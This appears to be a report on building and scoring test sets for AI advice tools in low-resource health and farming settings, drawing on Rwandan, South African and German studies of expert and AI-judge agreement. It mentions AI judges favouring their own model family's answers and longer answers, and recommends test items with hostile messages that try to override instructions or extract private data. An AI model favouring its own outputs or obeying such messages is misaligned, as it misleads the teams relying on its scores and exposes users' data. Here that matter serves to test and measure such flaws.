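A new tool has no past users, so experts usually write both the questions and the answers. They can include dangers that users rarely mention, but their questions tend to be too specific. An agronomist writing a question about a pest will probably name the pest, while a farmer may know only that something is eating the maize.

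Another option is to collect questions from the people who will use the tool. *Designing Trust*, a guide from the global health nonprofit PATH to building medical test sets, compares several ways of doing this. In a workshop, organisers can check quality as they go, but participants must rely on memory. Journals and online forms can capture questions as they arise, but journals take more time and forms make quality harder to control. PATH and its partners used different mixes of these methods in three countries.

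| Country | Who asked | How they asked | Who answered | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 145 primary care nurses | Mainly voice recordings at workshops | 51 clinicians | 5,338 scenarios |
| Nigeria | 283 community health extension workers | A web form during daily work, over three months | 66 doctors | Over 9,000 question-answer pairs in five languages |
| Rwanda | 101 community health workers | Voice recordings in a phone app, over three weeks | 20 clinicians | About 5,600 scenarios |

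In Kenya, the team planned for 125 nurses to produce 40 questions each. Some nurses couldn't reach 40 and some questions were poor, so PATH advises collecting more questions than the target.

Public datasets take the least work, because a team only has to pick the relevant questions and adapt them. But their creators had other users in mind, and Collis and colleagues note that many existing test sets for lower-resource languages contain errors or fit the culture badly. Developers also train models on text from the web, so a model's training data may include a public set's answers.

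OpenAI suggests mixing data from current users, historical logs and questions that experts have written and answered. This makes sense because the sources have different gaps. Logs show how people phrase their questions, and experts can add emergencies that haven't happened yet.

A team can also ask a language model to invent questions. *AI Evals* warns that a plain request for test questions produces generic, repetitive ones. It recommends first listing the ways messages vary, which for a farming advice tool might be the crop, the problem and how much detail the farmer gives. The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, has the model add more, and then has it turn each combination into a message in a separate step. The guide still considers invented questions unreliable for medicine, lower-resource languages and groups underrepresented in the model's training data. Most tools in this field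 involve at least one of these. Invented questions also don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. They are probably best used here to fill a known gap, with a native speaker and a domain expert checking the result.

### What the questions need to cover

A random sample of past messages will mostly cover common topics. If 2% of a helpline's messages are emergencies, a random sample of 50 will contain one on average and has a 36% chance of containing none. The team therefore has to add emergencies deliberately, which means the average score no longer reflects performance on the helpline's usual mix of messages.

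Suppose the final test has 10 emergencies and 40 ordinary messages, and the system handles 5 of the emergencies and 38 of the ordinary messages correctly. Its raw score is 86%. Weighting the results by how often each kind of message arrives raises the score to about 94%. The weighted score is a better estimate of how the system handles a typical message, but emergencies still need a separate score.

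How people write and speak matters as much as the topic. Collis and colleagues give two examples from Hindi. The word for paddy rice can be spelled "dhaan" or "dhan", and two of the best translation models sometimes translate it as money. Another system transcribed a farmer's pronunciation of "mushroom" as a similar-sounding word, translated that as "mosquitoes", and searched for the wrong thing. A test with only standard spellings and typed questions would miss both errors.

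The playbook's November draft asks for variety in tone, length, spelling and language, including messages that switch between languages. It also asks for requests that the tool isn't meant to handle and for hostile messages, such as abuse, attempts to override the developer's instructions and attempts to extract private data. For a pregnancy helpline, the set might include these:

| Kind of message | Imagined example | What a good reply does |
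|---|---|---|
| Common question | Nausea in the second month | Gives practical advice and says when to seek care |
| Rare emergency | Heavy bleeding, described in three misspelled words | Offers a nurse immediately |
| Mixed languages | A question half in Swahili and half in English | Answers in words the woman can follow |
| Outside the tool's scope | A request for help with a loan | Explains what the helpline covers and suggests where to go |
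| Hostile | An instruction to reveal another woman's messages | Refuses |

### The Rwandan study

One of the most detailed accounts of building and using a set of test questions and ideal answers comes from Rwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams et al., *Nature Health*, February 2026) tested whether language models could advise community health workers, who have narrow training and provide much of the country's frontline care. The study's lead authors work for PATH and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company.

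In December 2024, 101 workers from four districts attended one-day workshops. They learned to describe a case in a fixed order: how the patient presented, the relevant history, their own assessment, what they did or recommended, and what they wanted to ask a clinician. Over three weeks, they recorded cases in Kinyarwanda on a phone app. Each worker aimed for at least 60 cases, and they submitted 7,143 in total.

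Six nurses listened to the recordings and read machine transcripts of them. They rejected 1,534, or 21%, because the case didn't follow the format or lacked information a clinician would need, or because the audio was incomplete or inaudible. The remaining 5,609 questions included 1,133 on malaria and 802 on maternal and newborn health, the two largest named categories. Eight linguists corrected the transcripts against the audio and then corrected the English machine translations. Two supervisors rechecked a tenth of each linguist's work.

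Fourteen general practitioners (GPs) and six senior nurses answered 5,422 of the questions as if they were staffing an advice line. Four general-purpose language models and Meditron-70B, an open medical language model, answered the same questions.

The researchers then drew 524 questions at random, 416 to be judged in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Six senior doctors scored the clinician's answer and the five models' answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria:

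- agreement with medical consensus
- comprehension of the question
- medical knowledge
- logical reasoning
- irrelevant content
- omission of important information
- severity of possible harm
- likelihood of harm
- clear communication
- understanding of the local context
- demographic bias

Most of these came from a framework that Google used for its medical model Med-PaLM 2, and the researchers added or adapted the last two after consulting people in Rwanda. Two doctors scored each answer independently and then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors couldn't resolve their disagreements, leaving 506.

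In English, Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B 3.99. All five scored higher than the clinicians on every criterion. Gemini-2-Flash led the GPs by 0.83 points on average, and by 0.38 to 1.10 points on individual criteria. Its scores also varied less across topics. Its lowest topic average was 4.32, for water, sanitation and hygiene, where the GPs had their highest, 3.99. These are old models, and current ones would probably do better.

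In Kinyarwanda, Meditron-70B's answers were unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English, but still scored higher than the clinicians. The doctors judged different questions in each language, so some of that small drop could come from the questions or from how the doctors scored in each language.

The study also published what it paid for each step.

| Step | Cost in US dollars |
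|---|---|
| Nurse screens a recording | 0.48 |
| Linguist reviews a question | 1.13 |
| Senior nurse answers a question | 3.80 |
| GP answers a question | 5.43 |
| Model answers in English | 0.0035 |
| Model answers in Kinyarwanda | 0.0044 |
| Doctor evaluates a question-answer pair | 9.17 |

Rutunda and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' answers cost more than 500 times as much as the models', though they think the consulting fees overstate what clinicians normally cost. Model answers cost more in Kinyarwanda than in English because developers pay by the token, a word or piece of a word, and the models split Kinyarwanda text into more tokens. The average answer used 1,173 tokens in Kinyarwanda and 905 in English, despite similar word counts.

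At these rates, the fees for the full set of questions and clinicians' answers come to at least $30,000. Fees for a 50-question set would be about $350, not counting staff time, travel, phones and software, so a small nonprofit could afford the fees.

Having experts check answers costs far more than generating them. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, expert review would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the study's rate. Rutunda and colleagues therefore call for automated scoring.

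### What a live helpline would add

A live helpline would receive worse questions than these. The researchers wanted complete questions that an expert could answer, so the organisers told the workers to record in a quiet place and to include details such as the patient's age and gender. The nurses then removed many of the recordings that fell short. A live service can't discard a fifth of its messages, and the best reply to an incomplete one is often a follow-up question, which this dataset doesn't test. The nurses didn't note why they rejected the 1,534 recordings, so nobody can tell how many were vague and how many were inaudible.

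The models were also given transcripts that linguists had corrected, while a real system would have to work with its speech recogniser's raw output. The study is therefore more a test of the models than of a complete system. A useful follow-up would be to give the models the uncorrected transcripts of the same questions and measure how far the scores fall.

Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that a single question and answer doesn't fully reflect daily practice, where a worker may need several exchanges to resolve a difficult case. They add that workers might not follow the advice.

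The participants may not be typical either. The head of the national community health programme recommended them, and PATH explains that the government had already given smartphones to workers in the four districts. A target of 60 cases in three weeks may also have led some workers to use old or imagined cases, so the mix of topics may not match what they would ask a helpline.

Only 56 of the 5,609 questions were about epidemics and 72 were about gender-based violence, so a random sample of 524 would include about five on epidemics and seven on gender-based violence. PATH's guide recommends choosing evaluation questions by category, including disease, region and patient's age, so that the smaller set represents the larger one. Bad advice about gender-based violence could put someone in danger, so a team would need to go further and include more questions on it than a representative set would.

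The researchers note that the evaluators also seemed to favour the models' longer, more structured answers. The GPs scored fairly well on avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) but only 3.38 on omissions.

In an example from the study, a worker asks how to help a 52-year-old woman, weighing 38 kilograms, who has become distressed during discussions commemorating the 1994 genocide. The clinician replies in one paragraph, suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder and saying that she needs a psychiatrist. Gemini-2-Flash gives calming exercises, possible places to refer her, dietary advice for her low weight, and tips for the worker's own wellbeing. Its reply ends with a question about what services are available locally.

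The model's answer gives the worker more steps to take immediately, but it is very long for someone reading on a phone beside a distressed woman. The model's lead is probably real, but the size of that lead is less certain. The clinicians earned a fixed fee per answer, so they had little reason to write more. PATH's guide says that evaluators don't see where an answer came from, but they could probably guess when one of the six was a short paragraph. A fairer comparison would set the same word limit for everyone.

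### Farm questions rarely have one right answer

The AIEP Initiative produced two golden datasets for agriculture, which differ in almost every respect.

| | AIEP's shared set | Digital Green's set |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Agronomists, plus common questions from 28,896 user messages | More than 2.2 million farmer queries |
| Source of answers | Agronomists wrote them | Reviewers from several disciplines vetted them |
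| Size | 114 | 5,000 for Bihar as of April 2025 |
| Languages | English | English and Hindi |

Digital Green's set is large enough to help train a model as well as test one. The organisation estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 pairs give adequate quality for the main crops and languages, and that specialised advice for diverse farmers requires more than 200,000.

The smaller set was meant for comparing models and ways of scoring them. When agronomists rated models' answers to its open-ended questions, all the models did very well, with no statistically significant differences between them. A team could take this as a sign that the models know the basics, at least in English, but couldn't use it to choose between them.

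Collis and colleagues found it hard to write non-trivial questions with only one right answer. For example, the right advice on fertiliser depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied, and what the farmer can find and afford, which may depend on government support schemes. The team also wrote multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to score but less like what farmers ask.

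The Rwandan format handles this problem by putting the context in the question. A team could do the same for farming by adding the soil, the previous crop and the farmer's budget, but the question would then look less like a real message. Collis and colleagues use the example of a farmer in Kenya's Embu County who says only that she grows beans and asks when to plant them. Her adviser checks the weather forecast before answering, so an ideal answer written in March could be wrong in April. To test this fairly, a team would have to store the forecast with the question or write the ideal answer as a rule that depends on the forecast.

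If only the farmer knows the missing detail, such as what they can afford, the ideal answer may be to ask for it. An answer that recommends a product the farmer can't afford may be agronomically correct but not ideal. In the AIEP survey, half of the farmers who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't find or afford what it required.

### Should experts write answers or correct drafts?

The November draft of the playbook tells teams not to have a language model write answers for experts to verify, because correcting an answer is harder than creating one. This is plausible, since an expert reading a fluent draft has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. If the draft comes from the model under test, the ideal answer may also keep that model's wording and omissions, and the system will then score well because it is being compared with its own output.

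The translation work in Rwanda offers some indirect evidence. For the first 2,784 questions, the linguists corrected drafts from Digital Umuganda's own translation tool and left only 21% unchanged. After the team switched to GPT-4o, the linguists left about 96% of the drafts unchanged. Rutunda and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's drafts were much better, which is probably the main reason. But the linguists may also have checked less carefully once the drafts read smoothly, and the number of edits alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

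The same problem affects Intelehealth, a telemedicine nonprofit that, according to Fuletra and You, treats how much doctors edit as a sign of its AI's quality. Medical advice is also harder to check than a translation, which a linguist can compare with the original.

A team could check how well its experts correct drafts by planting errors in a few drafts and counting how many the experts catch.

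However, experts who write answers from scratch can leave out a lot. The doctors in Rwanda marked the clinicians' answers down heavily for omissions and rated them below those of all five models. If a team had used the clinicians' answers as its golden answers, a metric such as precision would have penalised the models for correct advice the clinicians left out.

The best approach is probably for experts to write their own answers first, then read answers from one or more models and add any important points they missed. At the Rwandan rate for GPs, writing 50 answers costs about $270, so a small team saves little by starting from a model's drafts. For a set of several thousand, the saving is larger, and the case for the playbook's rule is weaker if the team has tested how well its experts catch errors.

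### Keeping the final test separate

Teams use some of their questions to improve the tool. They may put a few in the prompt as examples, fine-tune on others, or try several versions of the instructions and keep the one that scores highest. After that, those questions are no longer a fair test of how the tool handles new ones.

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its instructions on the same 50 questions, and every version would answer 80% of users' questions correctly. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will score about 90% by luck, and the team will think it has made progress even though users will notice no difference.

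*AI Evals* recommends splitting the data into three parts when building an automated scorer, and the same approach works for the tool itself. The training set supplies examples to learn from, the development set is for comparing versions, and the test set stays unused until the team has finished making changes. If the team then adjusts the tool because of the test results, it needs new test questions.

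A random split can still leak information if two parts contain the same question in different words. The Rwandan workers recorded about 70 cases each, and one person's cases may resemble each other, so keeping each worker's questions in one part would be safer.

Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers may train later models on it. The AIEP team withheld its 114 questions for this reason. The Rwandan researchers published their 524 questions with the answers and scores, which lets others check the study but makes those questions less reliable for testing future models. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a government health agency, shares the full dataset on request, so evaluators could use the roughly 4,900 other answered questions instead.

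### When the questions go out of date

A golden dataset also goes out of date. Users start asking about new things, the product gains features, and correct answers change when a government bans a pesticide or revises its malaria guidelines. *AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 new conversations at a time, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. Some should be chosen at random rather than from complaints, because a farmer who gets the wrong dose may never realise it and so never report it.

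The guide also suggests running a test less often, or retiring it, if the system always passes. This saves money on ordinary questions, but it seems unwise for emergencies. A helpline that has always offered a nurse to women with heavy bleeding could stop doing so after a model update, and the team would want to find out from a test before it affected anyone.

Changing the questions makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. *AI Evals* accepts this and recommends tracking long-term progress with product measures, such as the number of active users. If the old version of a tool is still available, a team can also run it on the new questions to show a funder how answer quality has changed.

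## Can experts and AI judges be trusted to score the answers?

Once a team has questions and ideal answers, someone still has to decide whether each new answer is good enough. Teams usually treat domain experts as the final authority, but experts often disagree. A team needs to know how much they disagree before it can say whether an AI judge could score answers in their place.

### How much experts disagree

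The obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which two experts agree, but this can mislead when most answers are good. Suppose two nurses review the same 100 helpline replies, and each passes 90 of them. They both pass 82 and both fail 2, so they agree on 84%. That sounds respectable, but two people who each passed 90 replies at random would agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

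kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The nurses' kappa is 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 0.11. This low score is justified, because both nurses failed only 2 of the 18 replies that at least one of them failed. If each had passed 50 replies and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68.

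For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. They also use rank correlation, which measures only whether two raters put the answers in the same order. Suppose a clinician scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and an AI judge scores them 1, 2 and 3. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the weighted kappa is 0.25 because the judge scores every answer two points lower than the clinician. A team could use this judge to find out which version of its tool is better, but not to check whether the tool meets a pass mark that clinicians set.

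*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among ten physicians on MedQADE, a benchmark of German medical exam questions with answers from five language models. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions right or wrong, using a reference answer. On average, two physicians agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less on how difficult each question was, scoring 0.21 on a similar measure for larger groups. How much experts disagree therefore depends partly on what the rubric asks, so a team whose experts disagree should probably review its criteria before looking for better experts.

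Agreement was lower in Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used the scores that six doctors had given to clinicians' and models' answers in the study by Rutunda and colleagues. The average weighted kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.32, even though the doctors had discussed any scores more than one point apart. Kappa may be low partly because many scores were near the top of the scale, a pattern that also lowered kappa for the two nurses.

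The researchers didn't record the doctors' scores before the discussions, so nobody can tell how much the doctors changed their minds. A team can avoid this by saving each expert's first score. It should also keep the answers that experts can't agree on. These are probably among the hardest to judge, so dropping them makes any judge look better than it is.

### Setting up and checking an AI judge

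An AI judge's prompt usually contains the user's question, the system's answer, the rubric and the format for the scores. It may also contain an ideal answer and examples scored by experts. Williams and colleagues gave five models the full 11-item Rwandan rubric, four examples with human scores, and an instruction not to let length or phrasing affect the result. Each model returned 11 scores and a short justification.

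To check an AI judge, the team has it score answers that experts have already scored, leaving out any that appear in the judge's prompt. The team then compares the judge's scores with the experts' on each criterion and in each language. If the team adjusts the prompt to improve the match, it needs new expert-scored answers for the final check.

The natural standard for an AI judge is how well the experts agree with each other, but both have to be measured the same way. In MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues compared each judge with the majority view of all ten physicians. A majority view is less erratic than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. They therefore compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.71. The best of the nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69, so it was about as good as the physicians. It would have appeared better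 than them if compared with the kappa of 0.61 for pairs of physicians. The other eight judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.62.

An AI judge can be consistent without being accurate. When Williams and colleagues ran the same judge repeatedly on the same answers, the average kappa between its scores was 0.90. The average kappa between an AI judge and a doctor was 0.22. A team that checked only for consistency would have been wrongly reassured.

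AI judges also rarely abstain when they can't judge an answer. MedQADE allowed both physicians and models to abstain. The typical physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or less overall, and two of the best never did. A team therefore can't rely on the judge to flag answers for expert review and has to choose them itself.

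### Leniency, length and family

The table compares the five judges with the Rwandan doctors. An odds ratio above 1 in the third column means longer answers tended to get higher scores. For example, 1.20 means the odds of a higher score rose by 20% for each standard deviation of extra length.

| Scorer | Severity compared with the doctors | Odds ratio for length | Criteria matched, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
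| Doctors | | 1.20 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Close | 2.57 | 4 |
| MedGemma | More lenient | 1.11 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | Much harsher | 1.20 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Much more lenient | 3.38 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | More lenient | 1.98 | 0 |

A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. (The paper's discussion section lists only one match for GPT-5.) Claude was the closest overall, but answer length influenced it much more than it influenced the doctors, despite the instruction in the prompt. A team that chose Claude as a judge because its average scores were close to the doctors' could still end up with a tool that writes long answers, which are bad for people reading on small phones.

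Longer answers are sometimes better, so a judge that scores them higher isn't necessarily biased. A cleaner test is to add filler to an answer and see whether the judge prefers the padded version. *Judging the Judges* (2026) ran this test on five models. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured the longer versions, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on a general chat benchmark, but cautions that this may not hold for other rubrics and tasks. The bias has probably become smaller with newer models, but a team can check its own judge in an afternoon by padding 20 of its answers.

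Some models also favour answers from their own family, meaning other models from the same developer or line. In MedQADE, four of five judges marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth marked its own answers correct less often, by 4 points. Differences in answer quality can't explain these gaps, because the judges being compared scored the same answers. But a judge could also mark its own answers correct more often because it is lenient towards all answers. Subtracting its leniency towards other families' answers would separate this general leniency from favouritism.

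Williams and colleagues report that the Rwandan doctors favoured answers by fellow humans more strongly than any AI judge favoured answers from its own model family. This is hard to reconcile with the doctors' average scores, which were lower for the clinicians' answers than for any model's. The result may depend on how the analysis adjusted for other differences, such as length.

On potential for demographic bias, all the judges gave a perfect score to virtually all of the roughly 3,000 answers, while the doctors saw problems in some. Averaging the judges' scores could not fix this because they all shared the same failure. A team that relied on them would have concluded that its tool had no bias to worry about.

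### Rwanda and South Africa: why the results differ

Williams and colleagues think it would be premature to phase out human experts. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a calibrated group of AI judges is a trustworthy substitute for expert panels in the study's setting.

The study used 300 cases from public hospitals in South Africa. Panels of two specialists reviewed each case, agreed on a diagnosis, and then scored a language model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They also scored 30 diagnoses by the hospitals' own doctors. A "jury" of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) scored the same 330 diagnoses, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The jury's prompt included the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer.

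The jury's scores were about a point lower than the experts'. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which works like a conversion table from the jury's scores to the experts'. It might turn a 2 into a 3.1 and a 3 into a 3.8. The only rule is that raising the jury's score can never lower the converted score. They built the table from part of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times with different splits. For comparison, a second set of human panels rescored 30 of the diagnoses.

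| Quality | Jury's average error before calibration | Jury's kappa before | Jury's kappa after | Second human panels' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | −0.9 points | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Differential diagnosis (other plausible causes) | −1.3 points | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | −1.0 points | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | −0.9 points | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The calibrated jury agreed with the original panels at least as well as the second panels did, but only 30 diagnoses were rescored, so the figures for agreement between human panels are very uncertain. Calibration removed the jury's average error, but it couldn't make the jury better at telling safe diagnoses from dangerous ones, and agreement on safety barely rose. The jury's typical error on a single diagnosis was still more than a point on most qualities.

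These errors partly cancel out over many diagnoses. When the researchers ranked eight of the models that had made the diagnoses, the jury's scores put about nine in ten pairs in the same order as the panels' scores did, even before calibration. The jury's scores are therefore much better evidence of which model is best than of whether a particular patient's diagnosis is safe.

Several differences between the studies could explain their opposite conclusions:

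| | Rwanda | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Advice to community health workers | Diagnoses of hospital patients |
| Number of criteria | 11, including local context and demographic bias | 4, all clinical |
| Correct answer in the judge's prompt | No | Yes |
| Scores calibrated to experts' | No | Yes |
| Test in a lower-resource language | Yes, Kinyarwanda | No |
| Main standard of success | Average score within 0.2 points of the doctors' | Agreement, average error and ranking, compared with other experts |

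The standard of success and the calibration probably explain much of the difference between the South African and Rwandan results. Before calibration, the South African jury was off by 0.9 to 1.3 points, so it would have failed the Rwandan test on all four qualities. Calibration is designed to remove this kind of error. Williams and colleagues tried combining their judges with weights that brought the average scores closer to the doctors', and the best combination matched on five criteria instead of four. But they chose the weights using the same scores they then tested them on, so even that small improvement might not hold for other answers. A fairer comparison would be to calibrate the Rwandan judges one criterion at a time and test them on new answers.

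The other big difference seems to be whether the prompt included the correct answer. A judge given the panel's diagnosis only has to compare two texts, while a judge without it needs knowledge of medicine and local conditions. This may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro was far too lenient in Rwanda but about a point too harsh in South Africa. A judge with a reference answer can mark down every departure from it, even when the experts would tolerate some. Whatever the cause, a report that calls a model a "lenient judge" should also say what it was judging.

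Narrow criteria help too. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Clinicians wrote yes-or-no criteria for each HealthBench case, such as whether the answer gives the right dose, and GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria that OpenAI checked. It is easier to say whether an answer contains a dose than to rate how well it reflects the local context from 1 to 5.

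Language is a weaker explanation, because about four-fifths of the Rwandan questions were in English. In Kinyarwanda, the gap between judge and doctors widened by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. It narrowed for GPT-OSS, and the result for Gemini was too uncertain to show whether the gap widened or narrowed. GPT-5 and Claude scored more harshly in Kinyarwanda while MedGemma scored more leniently, so a team could not correct every judge with the same adjustment. The Kinyarwanda results come from only 108 questions.

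The South African method is not necessarily the better choice for a live helpline, because a specialist panel has to write a reference answer for each case. This is feasible for a golden dataset but not for thousands of new messages a day. The calibration also needed 330 expert-scored diagnoses, though the researchers could then apply it to 3,034 others.

### Dangerous mistakes, and mistakes by the experts

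A judge with a low average error can still miss something dangerous. Rouillard and colleagues therefore counted severe errors, where the original panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another scorer rated it at least three points higher. The jury's rate was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for the second human panels. They calculate a 96% probability that the jury's true rate is lower. That may be right, but the jury's rate is based on four errors and the human panels' rate on two at most.

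Combining judges helps when they make different mistakes, but these three models often made the same one, even though they came from three companies. On eight diagnoses, at least one model made a severe error, and on five of those, at least two did. In MedQADE, a majority vote of the best five-judge combination did no better than the best single judge.

Some of the errors attributed to the jury weren't its fault. In one case, the panel was worried about how doctors would treat a stroke in a young patient, but the jury's prompt didn't include the patient's age. In another, the panel marked a diagnosis as dangerous for leaving out tuberculosis, but the diagnosis did include it, so the jury was right to disagree.

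Williams and colleagues raise the same problem more generally. If language models can give better advice than clinicians, an AI judge might disagree with doctors because the judge is more accurate. Measuring agreement alone can't rule this out, so a large disagreement is a reason to review the case. The South African team did something like this with the hospitals' own diagnoses. When the jury used those diagnoses as the correct answers and gave the models low safety scores, the specialists were more likely to disagree with the hospital. A low score can therefore be a sign that the ideal answer in a golden dataset is wrong.

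### Judges in lower-resource languages

Evaluators are most tempted to use an AI judge in languages where expert speakers are scarce, which are also the languages models have been trained on least. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed how researchers deal with this, using the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned AI judges, 33 used them in multilingual or lower-resource settings.

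Lower-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only 8 of the 33, and 6 of those 8 focused mainly on South Asia. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba were the only languages from sub-Saharan Africa in the whole set.

In most papers (23), researchers compared the AI judge with people or with known correct labels in at least one language, though sometimes that language was English. One team built a judge of dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such check, including three in which AI judged answers in lower-resource languages. In one of these three, GPT-4o was the only judge of Nepali text, and the researchers justified this by citing earlier work on how many languages the model covers.

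When researchers tested judges in these languages, the results were often poor. A study of 25 languages found that judges' verdicts had low consistency, with an average kappa of about 0.3, and were particularly inconsistent in lower-resource languages. Larger models and multilingual training did not directly fix this. Another study found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

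Many of the models in these papers are now old, and the survey covers only one archive, so it may overstate how bad current judges are. It is stronger evidence that researchers regularly treat a good result in English as enough reason to use a judge in other languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a more recent multilingual study, recommends that teams check both the judge and the style of prompt separately for each language, and says its results are no reason to exclude lower-resource languages. For a tool that serves farmers in Pulaar, that means finding Pulaar speakers who know farming to score at least a sample of its answers.

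### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

A team can correct the overall pass rate if it knows its judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails. The team estimates both from a calibration set, a sample of answers that experts have marked as good or bad.

The judge's passes are a mixture of good answers that it rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

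observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

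Suppose a judge passes 80% of a helpline's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95. If its specificity is 0.90, the true pass rate is 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or 82%. If its specificity is 0.50, so that it passes half of all bad answers, the true pass rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 67%. In the second case, about 67 of every 100 answers are good, and the judge passes about 63 of them and about 17 of the 33 bad ones, for a total of 80.

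The same observed score can therefore mean one bad answer in six or one in three. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.90 in English and 0.50 in Swahili. A team that checked the judge only in English would report a pass rate of 82% for a Swahili service whose true rate is 67%.

An imperfect judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a tool that improves from 60% to 90% will appear to improve from 66% to 84%, a gain of 18 points instead of 30.

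The correction adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge in the first example scored 1,000 answers, and experts labelled 50 good answers and 50 bad ones to measure its mistakes. The raw pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, but that margin ignores the judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected rate a margin of about 7 points when specificity is 0.90 and about 15 points when it is 0.50.

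Running the judge on more answers doesn't solve this, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of expert labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge passes 30% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Even with unlimited test questions, it takes about 200 expert-labelled answers to get the margin of error below 5 percentage points. Bad answers are also hard to collect when a tool is good. If 80% of its answers are good, experts have to read about 250 to find 50 bad ones. Reading only the answers that the judge failed would be quicker, but it would distort the estimate by leaving out the bad answers that the judge passed.

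### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes that the experts' labels are correct, which is optimistic when experts disagree as much as they did in Rwanda. It also requires yes-or-no verdicts, so a team with scores from 1 to 5 has to set a pass mark or use a more complicated version. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds the assumption that the calibration sample is independent of the test sample.

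The most fragile assumption is that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the test answers as for the calibration set. Whether the judge passes an answer should depend only on whether the answer is good, not on its length, its language or the model that wrote it. Any of the biases described above can violate this assumption.

Suppose the old version of an AI farm adviser is right 70% of the time, and a new version that gives shorter answers is right 75% of the time. On the old version's answers, the team correctly measures the judge's sensitivity as 0.9 and its specificity as 0.8. But the judge is biased towards long answers, so its sensitivity falls to 0.8 on the new version's answers, while its specificity stays the same. The judge passes 69% of the old answers and 65% of the new ones. If the team corrects both pass rates with the figures it measured on the old version,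 it will estimate that the old version is right 70% of the time and the new one 64%, and it would reject the better version.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data, where reusing one calibration for two models gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends watching the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies any mistake in its inputs. Even a judge that looks adequate on one model's answers can be close to useless on another's. For biology questions, J for one judge was 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. For mathematics, the figures were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

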